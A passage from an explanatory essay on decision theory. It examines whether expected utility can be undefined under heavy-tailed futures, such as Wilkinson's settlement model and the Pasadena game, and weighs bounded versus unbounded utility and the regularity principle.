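The model starts at some distant time, perhaps a thousand or a billion years from now. Present evidence doesn't support specific predictions about that time, only that general physical trends will continue. Wilkinson thinks it would be wildly overconfident to give life no chance of surviving until then.

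After that time, life is spread over separate settlements. In any period, each settlement has a fixed chance of dying out and a fixed chance of founding another, and what happens to one does not affect the others. That independence is plausible if the universe's accelerating expansion eventually carries the settlements so far apart that not even light can pass between them. Wilkinson also assumes that a settlement is at least as likely to found another as it is to die out.

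The value produced each year is proportional to the number of settlements. Total value therefore depends on the number of settlement-years, so ten settlements that each last a thousand years count as 10,000 settlement-years. Wilkinson gives an average settlement-year a 50 percent chance of being worth some fixed positive amount and a 50 percent chance of being worth an equally large negative amount, whatever the number of settlements.

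The growth and decline of the settlements is a birth-and-death process. If births and deaths are equally likely, the number of settlements changes like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin, bets one coin on each fair coin flip, and stops when the money is gone. The chance that the process lasts for more than 100 births and deaths in total is about 8 percent. The chance is about 0.8 percent for 10,000 and 0.08 percent for a million. Lasting a hundred times longer is only ten times less likely, so the tail exponent is 1/2.

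The total number of settlement-years has the same tail. With more settlements, births and deaths come closer together, but more settlements are alive between them. These effects cancel, so each birth or death adds half an average settlement lifetime to the total, however many settlements there are.

The exact formula for total value is complicated, so Wilkinson replaces it with a simpler distribution that behaves similarly, the Aquila game. The probability density of a total value v is

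p(v) = k / (b + |v|√|v|),

where k and b are positive constants. For large values, b hardly matters, and the density falls in proportion to |v|^(−3/2). The probability of a total beyond u is then proportional to 1/√u, on the negative side as well as the positive. This is a tail exponent of 1/2, low enough to make the expectation undefined.

### How closely births and deaths must match

The argument for a tail exponent of 1/2 assumed that births and deaths were equally likely. A footnote in Wilkinson's paper gives the exact distribution for any birth rate L and death rate M. For large totals, its density is proportional to

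|v|^(−3/2) × e^(−(√M − √L)²|v|).

The first factor is the Aquila tail. The second shrinks exponentially unless L = M. An exponential eventually falls faster than any power law, so the finite totals have a heavy tail only when L and M are exactly equal.

When deaths outnumber births, we can calculate the mean total, T, by measuring time in average settlement lifetimes, so that M is 1 and L is the average number of settlements that each one founds. On average, the first settlement lasts one lifetime and founds L others, each of which starts a family with the same mean total. So T = 1 + L × T, which gives T = 1/(1 − L). With time measured in years, the mean is 1/(M − L) settlement-years.

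| New settlements founded by each (L) | Chance that settlements never die out | Mean total if they do die out, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 1.01 | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |

When L is 0.99, the distribution resembles that of the Aquila game up to totals of about 40,000 lifetimes, beyond which its exponential decline dominates. When L is greater than M, the probabilities in the footnote's formula add up to only M/L. The remaining probability is the chance that the settlements never die out and the total is infinite.

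Wilkinson is right that the expectation is undefined whenever births are at least as frequent as deaths. But when births are more frequent, it is undefined because the future might be infinitely good or infinitely bad, and he set out to show that the problem arises even when every outcome has a finite value. With known rates, the model is an example of this only if births and deaths are exactly equally frequent, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be.

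If the rates are uncertain, they don't have to match exactly for the mean total to be infinite. For example, if M is 1 and L is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the gap M − L is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean total is finite for any particular gap above zero, but the overall mean depends on the average of 1/(M − L) over all possible gaps. Gaps larger than one in a million contribute 13.8 to this average, gaps larger than one in a trillion contribute 27.6, and gaps larger than 10^−100 contribute 230. The contribution keeps growing without limit as smaller gaps are included, so the average is infinite.

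The gap can have any distribution whose probability density is close to some positive number f for gaps between 0 and a small number d. Gaps between e and d, where e is smaller still, contribute about f × ln(d/e) to the average. This grows without limit as e approaches zero, so the average is infinite however small f is. If the future is equally likely to be good or bad, the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, so the expectation is undefined.

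The resulting tail is lighter than Aquila's. In the uniform example, the chance that the total exceeds u lifetimes is about 1/(2u) when u is large, which is a tail exponent of 1. With a ceiling of 10^54 lifetimes, the mean total is about 63 lifetimes when L is uniformly distributed, compared with about 10^27 when births match deaths exactly.

Some kinds of uncertainty leave the mean finite. If a person is sure that L is at most 0.99, the mean is no more than 100 lifetimes. The mean is also finite if very small gaps are improbable enough. For example, if the chance of a gap smaller than x is x², the average of 1/(M − L) is only 2. The disagreement is therefore about how much probability to give to rates that nearly match. Allowing for the possibility that births exceed deaths adds a chance of an infinite total. Even if those infinite futures are ignored, the finite totals still have an infinite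 mean if the density of the gap is positive around zero.

A similar problem can arise with a single settlement that never founds another. Suppose its annual risk of extinction is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one in a thousand. Then it has about a one in a thousand chance of lasting more than a million years, and about a one in a million chance of lasting more than a billion. Its expected lifetime is infinite. So a limit on the number of settlements doesn't guarantee a finite mean unless something also limits how long they last.

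Past survival cannot provide that limit, because it rules out only high risks, and a finite mean depends on ruling out very low ones. Newberry cites research that used the age of our species to estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Sen's argument that space is unstable would mean the risk is not exactly zero. However, his figure of less than 1 in 10 billion per year is also an upper limit, and Newberry cites an estimate of this risk as low as 1 in 10^600 per year.

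The Doomsday Argument also leads to the same kind of tail. It treats each person as equally likely to be anywhere in the birth order of everyone who will ever live. The total number of people is then the number born so far, about 100 billion, divided by a random number between 0 and 1. This total has a 1 percent chance of exceeding 10 trillion, and its mean is infinite. Newberry considers the argument highly contentious and at most a starting point that should be revised using other evidence.

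### Objections to the model

Wilkinson considers the objection that settlements cannot keep multiplying forever. He replies that we do not know this, so endless growth should receive some probability. He adds that the model does not require endless growth, because every total in the Aquila game is finite. This second reply does not answer the objection, because the totals have no upper limit and the model therefore still requires enough resources for any number of settlement-years.

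In Sen's account of unstable space, people spread to many worlds so that some survive when bubbles destroy others. Distances double about every 10 billion years, so the number of worlds must grow eightfold in that time to keep at least one in each region that light can cross. Even if each world needed only one star, 10^23 stars would run out after about 25 doublings, or roughly 250 billion years. No new settlements could then form, and the remaining ones would disappear one by one. If there are at most N settlements and each has a known death rate M, their expected combined lifetime is at most N/M settlement-years.

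The model therefore depends on giving some probability to physics that removes the ceiling, but that physics may also weaken another of the model's assumptions. Accelerating expansion isolates settlements, but it also limits the number of galaxies they can reach. If dark energy fades, settlements can reach any number of galaxies, but light can eventually travel between any two of those galaxies, so a disaster that spreads at the speed of light could reach every settlement. New universes could provide both isolation and unlimited room. Distance might also protect settlements well enough without complete isolation, because a disaster that spreads slowly or fades with distance would leave most of them unharmed.

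Another objection is that some exotic physical event could destroy every settlement at once. If births match deaths and the annual risk of such an event is known to be h, the mean total is 1/h settlement-years, which is finite. Wilkinson replies that such events may be physically impossible. If there is any probability that they are, there is some chance of a future like the Aquila game, and that chance, however small, makes the overall expectation undefined.

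If settlements multiply quickly enough, the expectation can be undefined even when a universal disaster is certain to happen eventually. Suppose the number of settlements grows by about 2 percent every thousand years, and the chance of a disaster that destroys them all is 1 percent every thousand years. The total is certain to be finite. But the chance of survival halves roughly every 69,000 years, and the number of settlements quadruples in that time, so the tail exponent is 1/2, as in the Aquila game. This does not require births to match deaths. The mean is infinite whenever the growth rate is at least as high as the disaster rate, if nothing else limits growth.

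The remaining objection is that good and bad futures are not equally likely. Wilkinson agrees, and suggests that future civilizations will more likely try to make their descendants happy than miserable, and will have better technology for doing so. Others may be more pessimistic, but he replies that both tails of the distribution stay heavy either way.

This reply assumes that the chance of a bad future does not depend on the future's size. If larger futures were more reliably good, the losses could have a finite sum. With Aquila's tail exponent of 1/2, this would require the share of bad futures to fall more than tenfold for every hundredfold increase in settlement-years. The expected utility would then be plus infinity.

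## Whether utility has a highest and a lowest value

Even if physics allows any number of lives, expected utility can still be finite, because an enormous physical outcome need not have enormous utility. A bounded utility function has a ceiling that no outcome exceeds, however good, and a floor that no outcome falls below, however bad. A simple example for good outcomes is

U = 1 − 1/(1 + x),

where x is the amount of some good, such as years of happy life. The utility is 0.5 when x is 1, 0.9 when x is 9 and 0.99 when x is 99. More is always better, but the utility never reaches 1. For bad outcomes we can apply the same formula to the size of the loss and put a minus sign in front, so that a loss of 99 units has a utility of −0.99.

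With this function, every action has a finite expected utility, whatever the probabilities. Each utility lies between −1 and 1 and the probabilities add up to 1, so the positive terms can't total more than 1 and the negative terms can't total less than −1. If the St Petersburg game pays its prizes in units of x, its expected utility is 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/9 + 1/17 + …, or about 0.76, the same as the utility of receiving about 3.2 units for certain. The Pasadena game's expected utility is 1/3 − 1/6 + 1/11 − 1/20 + …, or about 0.225, regardless of the order in which the terms are added. Replacing an ordinary result with either game, with a probability of one in a million, changes an action's expected utility by at most two millionths.

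If utility has both an upper and a lower bound, expected utility is defined without any assumption about the tails of the probability distribution or about cosmology. Some decision theorists think rational preferences must have such bounds, but others think the bounds lead to choices no reasonable person would make.

### Axioms that force a bound

Decision theorists usually derive utilities from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Their theorem covers gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the axioms put no limit on utility for those gambles. The same axioms do limit utility when they are extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

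Continuity, one of the axioms, fails for the St Petersburg game. Suppose S is better than b, and b is better than a. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of S, and a otherwise, is worse than b. If S is the St Petersburg game, no positive chance is small enough. Even a 1/2^100 chance of the game is at least as good as the same chance of a version with capped prizes, and if the cap is high enough, the capped gamble is better than b.

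Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) recounts that Savage did not foresee that his axioms require utility to be bounded, and that he and Peter Fishburn discovered this later. The axioms require it because a contradiction follows if utility has no upper limit. In that case, they allow a St Petersburg game G, with prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, and G is better than getting any one of its prizes for certain. Let G+ be the same game with the smallest prize raised from 2 to 4.

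- G+ is better than G, because the games differ only when the first flip lands heads, and then G+ pays more. This is an application of Savage's sure-thing principle.
- G is better than every prize that G+ can pay. Under Savage's seventh axiom, a gamble that is at least as good as every possible prize of another gamble is at least as good as that gamble. So G is at least as good as G+.

The two conclusions cannot both be true. The seventh axiom only requires a gamble's value to lie within the range of its prizes, but Goodsell (2023) points out in *Unbounded Utility* that the St Petersburg game violates it, because every prize the player could win is worth less than the game itself.

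### Christiano's proof

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. His proof needs only an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, meaning that a 50% chance of the next outcome, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting the current one for certain. The utilities don't have to be numbers, but 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, with 0 for nothing, would be an example.

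Under the dominance principle in the proof, replacing every prize in a gamble with a better one makes the whole gamble better, even if there are infinitely many prizes or the prizes are themselves gambles. The following gamble, with a better replacement for each prize, produces the contradiction.

| Prize | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 for sure |
| 1 | 1/3 | an even chance of 3 or 0 |
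| 3 | 1/6 | an even chance of 9 or 0 |
| 9 | 1/12 | an even chance of 27 or 0 |
| … | … | … |

After the replacements, the chance of winning 1 is 1/3, the chance of winning 3 is half of 1/3, or 1/6, the chance of winning 9 is half of 1/6, or 1/12, and so on. The chance of winning nothing is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + …, which adds up to 1/3. These are the same probabilities as in the original gamble, so the dominance principle implies that the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible.

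A critic objected that the proof allows gambles with infinitely many prizes without stating this assumption. Christiano replied that the proof explicitly assumed preferences over every possible probability distribution from the start, and that one could plausibly reject this premise. He thinks people with unbounded utilities should reject it more drastically than the critic proposed. He denies only that someone can adopt unbounded utilities without changing anything else in decision theory.

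### Why infinitely many prizes might not matter

Almost everyone accepts the dominance principle for gambles with finitely many prizes, so a defender of unbounded utility could keep that version and reject the infinite one. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the usual reasons for the finite version support the infinite one equally well. Their version, the Countable Sure Thing Principle, applies to any finite or infinite list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If one option is at least as good as another given each possibility on the list, and better given some of them, it is better overall.

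In their example, Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game and to add $100. The ride to make the swap costs $50, so the trip seems worthwhile. When Lin arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has turned out to be worth $16. Her own ticket is still undecided and worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the other ticket had paid. By following her preferences at each step, she has done worse than if she had stayed at home.

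Planning ahead does not fully protect Lin. In a variant of the story, the stranger comes to her and will tell her how her ticket turned out before offering the swap. Lin knows that, whatever she hears, she will then pay $100 to swap it, which now looks to her like a bad deal. So she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have met the stranger, kept her ticket and paid nothing.

Russell and Isaacs derive a condition on rational preference, Limitedness, which forbids an endless series of gambles each at least twice as good as the last. Limitedness allows some infinite utilities. For example, a person who considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park can satisfy it. If all utilities are ordinary numbers, however, Limitedness amounts to requiring that utility be bounded.

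### Keeping utility unbounded

One way to keep unbounded utility is to restrict the gambles that preferences have to rank. Wakker thinks Savage's mistake was to require a complete ranking of all gambles, including those without a finite expected utility. He relaxes only that requirement and proves that Savage's other axioms are then compatible with unbounded utility. The theorem covers gambles whose value changes by an arbitrarily small amount when their payoffs are capped at a high enough level. This includes gambles whose payoffs follow a bell curve but excludes the St Petersburg game.

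Others had taken similar approaches. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gave axioms that allow some gambles with infinitely many outcomes, as long as each permitted gamble has a finite expectation. Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) relaxed the requirement of a complete ranking, although Wakker found that it left many problems open. Dillenberger and Krishna's *Expected utility without bounds* (2014) later gave a simple proof for continuous utility functions.

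People may still face a gamble that a theorem leaves out. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that they never do, because anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is pretending to have an unlimited bank. Goodsell answers that nobody has to guarantee the prizes. The chance of receiving a prize can fall as the prize grows, provided it falls slowly enough. Whether it does is a question about the world, and Goodsell thinks it would be optimistic to try to answer it from decision theory. Jeffrey's argument does not apply to Wilkinson's settlement model, for example, because that model has no bookmaker.

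Goodsell therefore keeps the troublesome gambles and gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle. He compares an ordinary St Petersburg game with one that starts counting at the second flip. The two games give the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good. Suppose that, counting from the second flip, the first heads took n flips. The second game then pays 2^n. The first pays 2 if the first flip landed heads and 2^(n+1) if it landed tails, which averages 2^n + 1. The first game is better by one unit for every n, so the Countable Sure Thing Principle implies that it is better overall, an inference Goodsell rejects.

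In *Decision theory unbound* (2024), Goodsell then proves that unbounded utility is consistent with the rest of the orthodox theory, including the sure-thing principle for finitely many possibilities, a complete ranking of gambles, and a rule that ranks a gamble higher if it gives better chances of reaching every level of utility. This answers the worst fear about unbounded utility, that any reasonable decision theory would contradict it. But Lin's predicament remains, because someone who follows Goodsell's theory must sometimes choose a gamble while knowing that they will wish they had chosen the other once they learn its result.

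### The devil's trades

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how bad the alternative is. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas compare the two in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), which begins with a thought experiment in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of 10 years, then for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

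| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 693 | 10^693 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts all of them almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A timid theory sometimes allows a person to refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. If a theory is not timid, some payoff is always large enough to make the next small drop in probability worthwhile. A long enough series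 of such trades leads from certainty to an arbitrarily small probability. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last gamble above the first, so it is reckless.

Under expected utility theory, being reckless about good outcomes means having no upper bound on utility, and being timid means having one. If the utility of x years of life is 1 − 1/(1 + x), the dying person accepts three trades and refuses the fourth, even if the devil offers 10^100 years instead of 10,000. A 0.997003 chance of 1,000 years has an expected utility of 0.996007, while a 0.996006 chance of any number of years has less than 0.996006. A higher bound or a slower approach to it only delays the refusal, because once a payoff has more than 99.9 percent of the maximum utility, no larger payoff can compensate for losing 0.1 percent of its probability.

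Beckstead and Thomas find problems with recklessness too. They construct a version of the St Petersburg game from recklessness alone, without assuming expected utility theory, that is better than each of its possible outcomes. Reckless people should also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any guaranteed finite reward. For example, if they prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough finite life to a guaranteed century of life, they should prefer the same chance of an endless life even more.

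### What a bound costs

Timidity has drawbacks even in choices that don't involve tiny probabilities. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, a fair coin toss leads to either a very long happy life or a short period of misery.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years already brings utility close to its maximum, the extra years in Option B add almost nothing, and an additional second of misery can outweigh them, even though Option B seems far better. With the example formula, the misery outweighs the extra years by a factor of about 300.

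A lower bound on utility leads to the same problem. An earlier version of *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2020) describes a coin flip in which tails gives one person an enjoyable day and heads makes 10^10 people suffer for a year. Someone whose utility is already near its lower bound at 10^10 sufferers would accept 10^80 sufferers on heads in return for a second enjoyable day on tails. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower bound even harder to defend than an upper one, because additional suffering does not seem to matter less as it accumulates. But if the probability distribution has heavy tails in both directions, a finite expected utility requires both bounds, including the less plausible lower one.

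A bound can also make choices depend on events that nobody can influence. Suppose a distant galaxy has a 10 percent chance of containing 10,000 units of happy life and is otherwise empty. On Earth, one option creates ten million units if the galaxy is inhabited. The other has an overall probability of 0.01 percent of creating 10,000 units, and can do so only if the galaxy is empty. The first option offers a thousand times as much with a thousand times the probability. Under the example formula, however, it adds only about 0.00001 to expected utility, because an inhabited galaxy already brings the total close to its maximum. The second adds about 0.0001, ten times as much. If the galaxy were certain to be empty and both options had the same probabilities of success as before, the first would be about a thousand times better.

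A bound on utility also doesn't prevent unlikely scenarios from dominating a decision. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was wonderful. If it was, utility is already near its maximum, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It can therefore be better to help a few people only if a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past than to help everyone alive only if the past was wonderful.

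These cases count against bounded utility, but some of the intuitions behind them are suspect. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which one group of people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as another group would to save 20,000. They use it to cast doubt on the feeling that long shots at huge rewards are foolish, but the experiment also casts some doubt on the feeling that 10^80 happy years are vastly better than 10^10, since nobody can picture either number. The galaxy case is less vulnerable, because the objection there is that something irrelevant has an influence.

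However, anyone who objects to that influence may have to object to unbounded utility as well. In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell examines the general principle that parts of the world an action cannot affect should not change how options rank. He shows that this principle is inconsistent with fanaticism, which is close to what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Restricted versions of the principle still support fanaticism, but they are less compelling than the general one, and he finds all the consistent views very strange.

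### Counting each life the same

Many people think each life matters equally, however many others there are, and so doubt that value has a limit. On the total utilitarian view, an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, so two happy lives are worth twice as much as one. If there could be any number of lives, total value has no maximum. Goodsell notes that much weaker views have the same consequence. If value rises only with the square root of the number of lives, a hundred times as many lives are worth ten times as much, and there is still no limit.

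He supports this with a case adapted from the philosopher Vann McGee. Suppose that n happy lives bring utility very close to its maximum. A fair coin decides whether the world contains one person or 100n babies. Someone must choose between giving the one person, if they exist, a chocolate bar and saving all the babies, if they exist, instead of one in a hundred. If utility is bounded and n is large enough, giving the chocolate bar has the higher expected utility. Goodsell finds this ridiculous, because the other option has the same probability of saving 99n more lives as the chocolate bar has of providing a trivial benefit.

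Another of his arguments concerns a population divided into many groups of, say, ten people. One policy is certain to save one person in each group, and the other saves either everyone or no one, with equal probability. Within any group, an even chance of saving ten seems better than saving one for sure. But if utility is bounded and saving one person per group already brings it near its maximum, the sure policy has the higher expected utility for the whole population.

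Goodsell also proves that arguments from what is best for each person to what is best overall can fail. He considers the principle that two gambles are equally good if every possible person has the same chances of each level of welfare under both. With infinitely many possible people, this principle conflicts with very weak principles of decision theory. He concludes that arguments for unbounded utility cannot use such person-by-person principles in full generality, and says that he built his own cases to avoid them.

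### Value and attitudes to risk

The view that each life counts the same is about how good outcomes are, and does not by itself determine how much risk to take for better ones. A person can hold that saving two million lives is exactly twice as good as saving one million, and still prefer saving a million for sure to an even chance of saving two million or none. In expected utility theory, this person's utility rises more slowly than total value. If it rises slowly enough, it has an upper limit even though total value has none. For example, the person's utility could be 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x is the total value of an outcome. The expected total value of an action may then be undefined while its expected utility is finite.

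This allows someone to accept the additive view and reject the undefined expectation, but it requires extreme attitudes to risk. With the example formula, a sure gain of 99 units is better than a 98 percent chance of gaining 10^100 units. For losses, the person becomes risk-seeking. A 98 percent chance of losing 10^100 units has a utility of −0.98 and a sure loss of 99 units has a utility of −0.99, so the person would accept a near-certain catastrophe to avoid a modest loss.

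On a rival theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, caution about risk does not justify a bound on utility. She represents caution by changing the weights on probabilities, while utilities measure how good the outcomes are. If a cautious person squares each probability, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize gets a weight of one in a million, but that chance is still better than a guaranteed unit of utility if the prize is worth more than a million units. Only a limit on the utility of outcomes would prevent this, and on her theory such a limit is most naturally a claim about how good outcomes can be.

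Placing the bound on utility very high makes the expectation finite but leaves most of the recklessness in place. Suppose utility reaches half its maximum at 10^30 lives. Decisions about thousands or billions of lives are then almost the same as on the additive view, but so are decisions about long shots. A one-in-10^20 chance of saving 10^30 lives is about 5,000 times better than saving a million for sure. Lowering the bound brings the problems of timidity into more ordinary choices.

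A person may also be unsure whether value has a bound. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle this uncertainty by maximizing expected utility across theories of value, giving any probability to a reckless theory makes them reckless too. Suppose someone gives 99 percent probability to the bounded formula and 1 percent to the additive view, and measures both on a common scale. The expected utility of a Pasadena game is then still undefined, just as it is for an action with a 1 percent chance of leading to such a game. Some other ways of handling uncertainty about value avoid this, but under the expected utility approach, the bound removes the undefined expectation only for a person who gives the unbounded view zero probability.

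## Whether extreme possibilities may be given zero probability

A person with unbounded utility could still avoid undefined expectations by giving the troublesome possibilities a probability of zero. A game that has no chance of taking place adds nothing to the good or the bad part of an expectation. Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson developed an argument that makes this look closed-minded:

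1. Whatever a person does, a Pasadena game might follow.
2. Anything that might happen should get a probability above zero.
3. Any positive probability of a Pasadena game makes an action's expected utility undefined.
4. So every action has an undefined expected utility.

In an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Hájek applied this reasoning to a choice between Chinese food and pizza. If both evenings have some tiny chance of ending in a Pasadena game, neither has an expected utility, and the theory cannot rank the two dinners. Wilkinson notes that, for someone who cares about the total value of the future, a chance of anyone playing the game at any time would be enough to cause the same problem.

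The third step follows from the tail test, so anyone who keeps unbounded utility and ordinary expected utility theory must deny either that the game might happen or that everything that might happen needs a positive probability. Philosophers call the principle in the second step "regularity".

### What "might happen" means

A Pasadena game is easy to imagine. A stranger could offer to flip a coin and bring about something good or bad depending on the result, or some natural process could produce value with the same chances. Wilkinson grants that this may be physically unrealistic, but it involves no contradiction. The philosopher Mark Colyvan objected that the choice whether to play is not a well-posed problem, and Hájek and Nover defended the problem against this objection in *Perplexing expectations* (2006). Hájek also accepts Richard Jeffrey's point that anyone who offers a game with unlimited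 prizes is lying. But a person who is nearly sure of this might still give the offer one chance in a trillion of being genuine, which is enough for the argument.

It is less clear whether being imaginable is enough for a positive probability. In *Staying Regular?*, a set of slides for a talk, Hájek tests several versions of regularity. One version gives a positive probability to anything that logic alone does not exclude. That includes "Clinton is the number 17", which a reasonable person can be certain is false. Another version gives a positive probability to every way the world could have been. That includes a world without thinking beings, but anyone who considers this possibility can rule it out.

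Hájek finds regularity most plausible when it covers only live possibilities, meaning those consistent with a person's beliefs, or those the person is not certain are false. In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang also finds several problems with the usual formulations and proposes a version that avoids most of them.

The argument works only if "might happen" means the same thing in its first two steps. If it means "is imaginable", a Pasadena game might happen, but regularity is false. If it means "is a live possibility", regularity is more plausible, but someone who is certain that no such game will ever take place can reject the first step. The dispute is then about whether that certainty is reasonable.

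### The case for regularity

The philosopher David Lewis argued for regularity on the grounds that people need to be able to learn. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so a person who initially gives a true hypothesis zero probability can never find out that it is true. Regularity prevents this by requiring every possibility to start with a probability above zero.

Other arguments appeal to human error. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, discusses the philosopher David Christensen's example of someone who has never made a mistake in balancing a chequebook. This record does not justify certainty that the latest balance is right, because a mistake is still possible. The physicist Sean Carroll makes a similar point about science, where even the most careful experiment can go wrong. Hájek and Jackson extend the point to mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture,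 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but they think a person with limited abilities should not be certain either way.

These arguments are strong against carelessly assigning zero probability. They support caution about any claim that rests on fallible reasoning, including the claim that a Pasadena game will never take place. But they do not show that regularity holds for every live possibility, and in some cases it cannot hold.

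### Where regularity fails

Suppose someone throws a dart at a line from 0 to 1, and every point is equally likely. The dart will hit some point, but no rule can give every point a positive probability. At most one point can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can have a probability above 1/3, at most three above 1/4, and so on. Every positive number is larger than one of these fractions, so we could put all the points with positive probability into a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list can contain all the points between 0 and 1. Nearly all of them must therefore have zero probability, although the dart could hit any of them. Hájek and Jackson give the physical example of a radium atom, which has zero probability of decaying at exactly noon.

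Greco describes a similar problem with a lottery that has one ticket for each whole number. If the lottery is fair and each ticket has a one-in-a-trillion chance, the first trillion and one tickets have a total probability above 1. Any other positive chance leads to the same contradiction.

Lewis answered by using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They work for the dart, but Hájek cites a proof by Alexander Pruss that whichever number system we use for probabilities, regularity fails if the set of possibilities is large enough. Hájek calls this an arms race that the opponent of regularity can always win.

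An infinitesimal chance of a Pasadena game might also undermine the third step, which assumes an ordinary positive probability. Hájek and Jackson note that in Pascal's wager, whether an infinitesimal probability cancels an infinite reward depends on their sizes. A defender of this approach would still have to explain why the game's probability should be infinitesimal rather than, say, one in a trillion.

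Greco's own objection to regularity is that there are far too many coherent hypotheses for anyone to consider them all, and that exact updating by Bayes' rule quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of beliefs grows. He suggests that people first build a small model of their situation, which omits most possibilities, and only then use probabilities. Someone choosing dinner this way would not include a Pasadena game in the model. People who have never heard of the game have a good excuse for omitting it, but someone who has just read Hájek and Smithson's argument needs a reason. Greco thinks the difference between open-minded and dogmatic people lies in how they build their models and is hard to capture in a formal rule.

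### Why the failure does not save the diner

The argument about dinner requires only a positive probability for one kind of game, which is a much weaker assumption than regularity. Someone can accept that the dart has zero probability of hitting exactly 1/2 without concluding anything about the game. Each point gets zero probability because there are so many other equally likely points, but nobody assigns zero to the left half of the line, even though it contains as many points as the whole line.

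A particular Pasadena game may have zero probability, like a single point on the line. For every number c between 1 and 2, there is a version of the game with all its payoffs multiplied by c, and no one can give each version a positive probability. But the whole family of versions can have a positive probability, just as the left half of the line does. If it does, the expectation is undefined, because every version has gains and losses at least as large as those of the original game. To avoid this, a person has to give zero probability to the whole family and to every other process that would make the expectation undefined.

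A similar point applies to one of Wilkinson's reasons for ruling out the game. People could face infinitely many different games but will face only finitely many, so perhaps we can know that the Pasadena game will not be among them. This argument has some force against a game with one exact list of payoffs, but much less against the claim that people will face some game with infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses.

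### Outcomes and distributions

Regularity could require a positive probability for every outcome, or for every probability distribution over outcomes. Wilkinson points out that a person can accept the first requirement without the second.

A player can give zero probability to the Pasadena game without giving zero probability to any of its payoffs. Suppose the person flipping the coin will stop after some maximum number of flips, and no one wins or loses anything if heads has not appeared by then. The player does not know the maximum, and gives a probability of 1/2 to one flip, 1/4 to two, 1/8 to three, and so on. This leaves zero probability for the original game, which has no maximum. Every gain and loss in the original game still has a positive probability, but the expected gains are only about 1.10 and the expected losses about 0.29, so the expected utility is about 0.81.

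The demand about distributions is stronger because it implies the demand about outcomes and is not implied by it. If a person gives the original game a positive probability p, every payoff in it gets a positive probability of at least p times its chance within the game. The player in the modified game gives every payoff a positive probability but gives the original game zero probability.

Taken literally, the stronger demand is also impossible to meet. A bent coin's chance of landing heads could be any number between 0 and 1, and no one can give each of those numbers a positive probability, for the same reason as with the dart. A more modest rule would require a positive probability for some distribution very close to each possible one. The player meets this rule too, at least for the Pasadena game. A version that stops after 1,000 flips differs from the original only if the first 1,000 flips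 all land tails, and the probability of that is about one in 10^301. No realistic series of observations could distinguish the two versions, but the shortened game has a finite expectation and the original has none.

Wilkinson's distinction therefore shows that a person can be open to any outcome without having an undefined expectation, but it doesn't give the player a reason to be certain that there is a maximum. Wilkinson suggests that the dire consequences of considering every distribution may be a reason not to require it. That reason is based on how the probabilities affect decisions, and the main complaint about dogmatism is that it is based on the same thing.

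### Knowing that the game will not happen

A more principled way to reach zero is to count everything a person knows as evidence, a view that Wilkinson takes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. The probability of a hypothesis is then its probability given all that knowledge, so anything the person knows to be false has a probability of zero. If we know that no one will ever play a Pasadena game, the argument fails at its first step. The same rule applies to ordinary knowledge, so awkward games don't need a special exception.

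Wilkinson suggests two ways a person might know that the game will not happen. They might know a physical law that every version of the game would break, or they might find the game so implausible that they can simply know it will not happen. The second suggestion is weaker. A ticket in a billion-ticket lottery will very probably lose, but many people would hesitate to say that its owner knows this before the draw.

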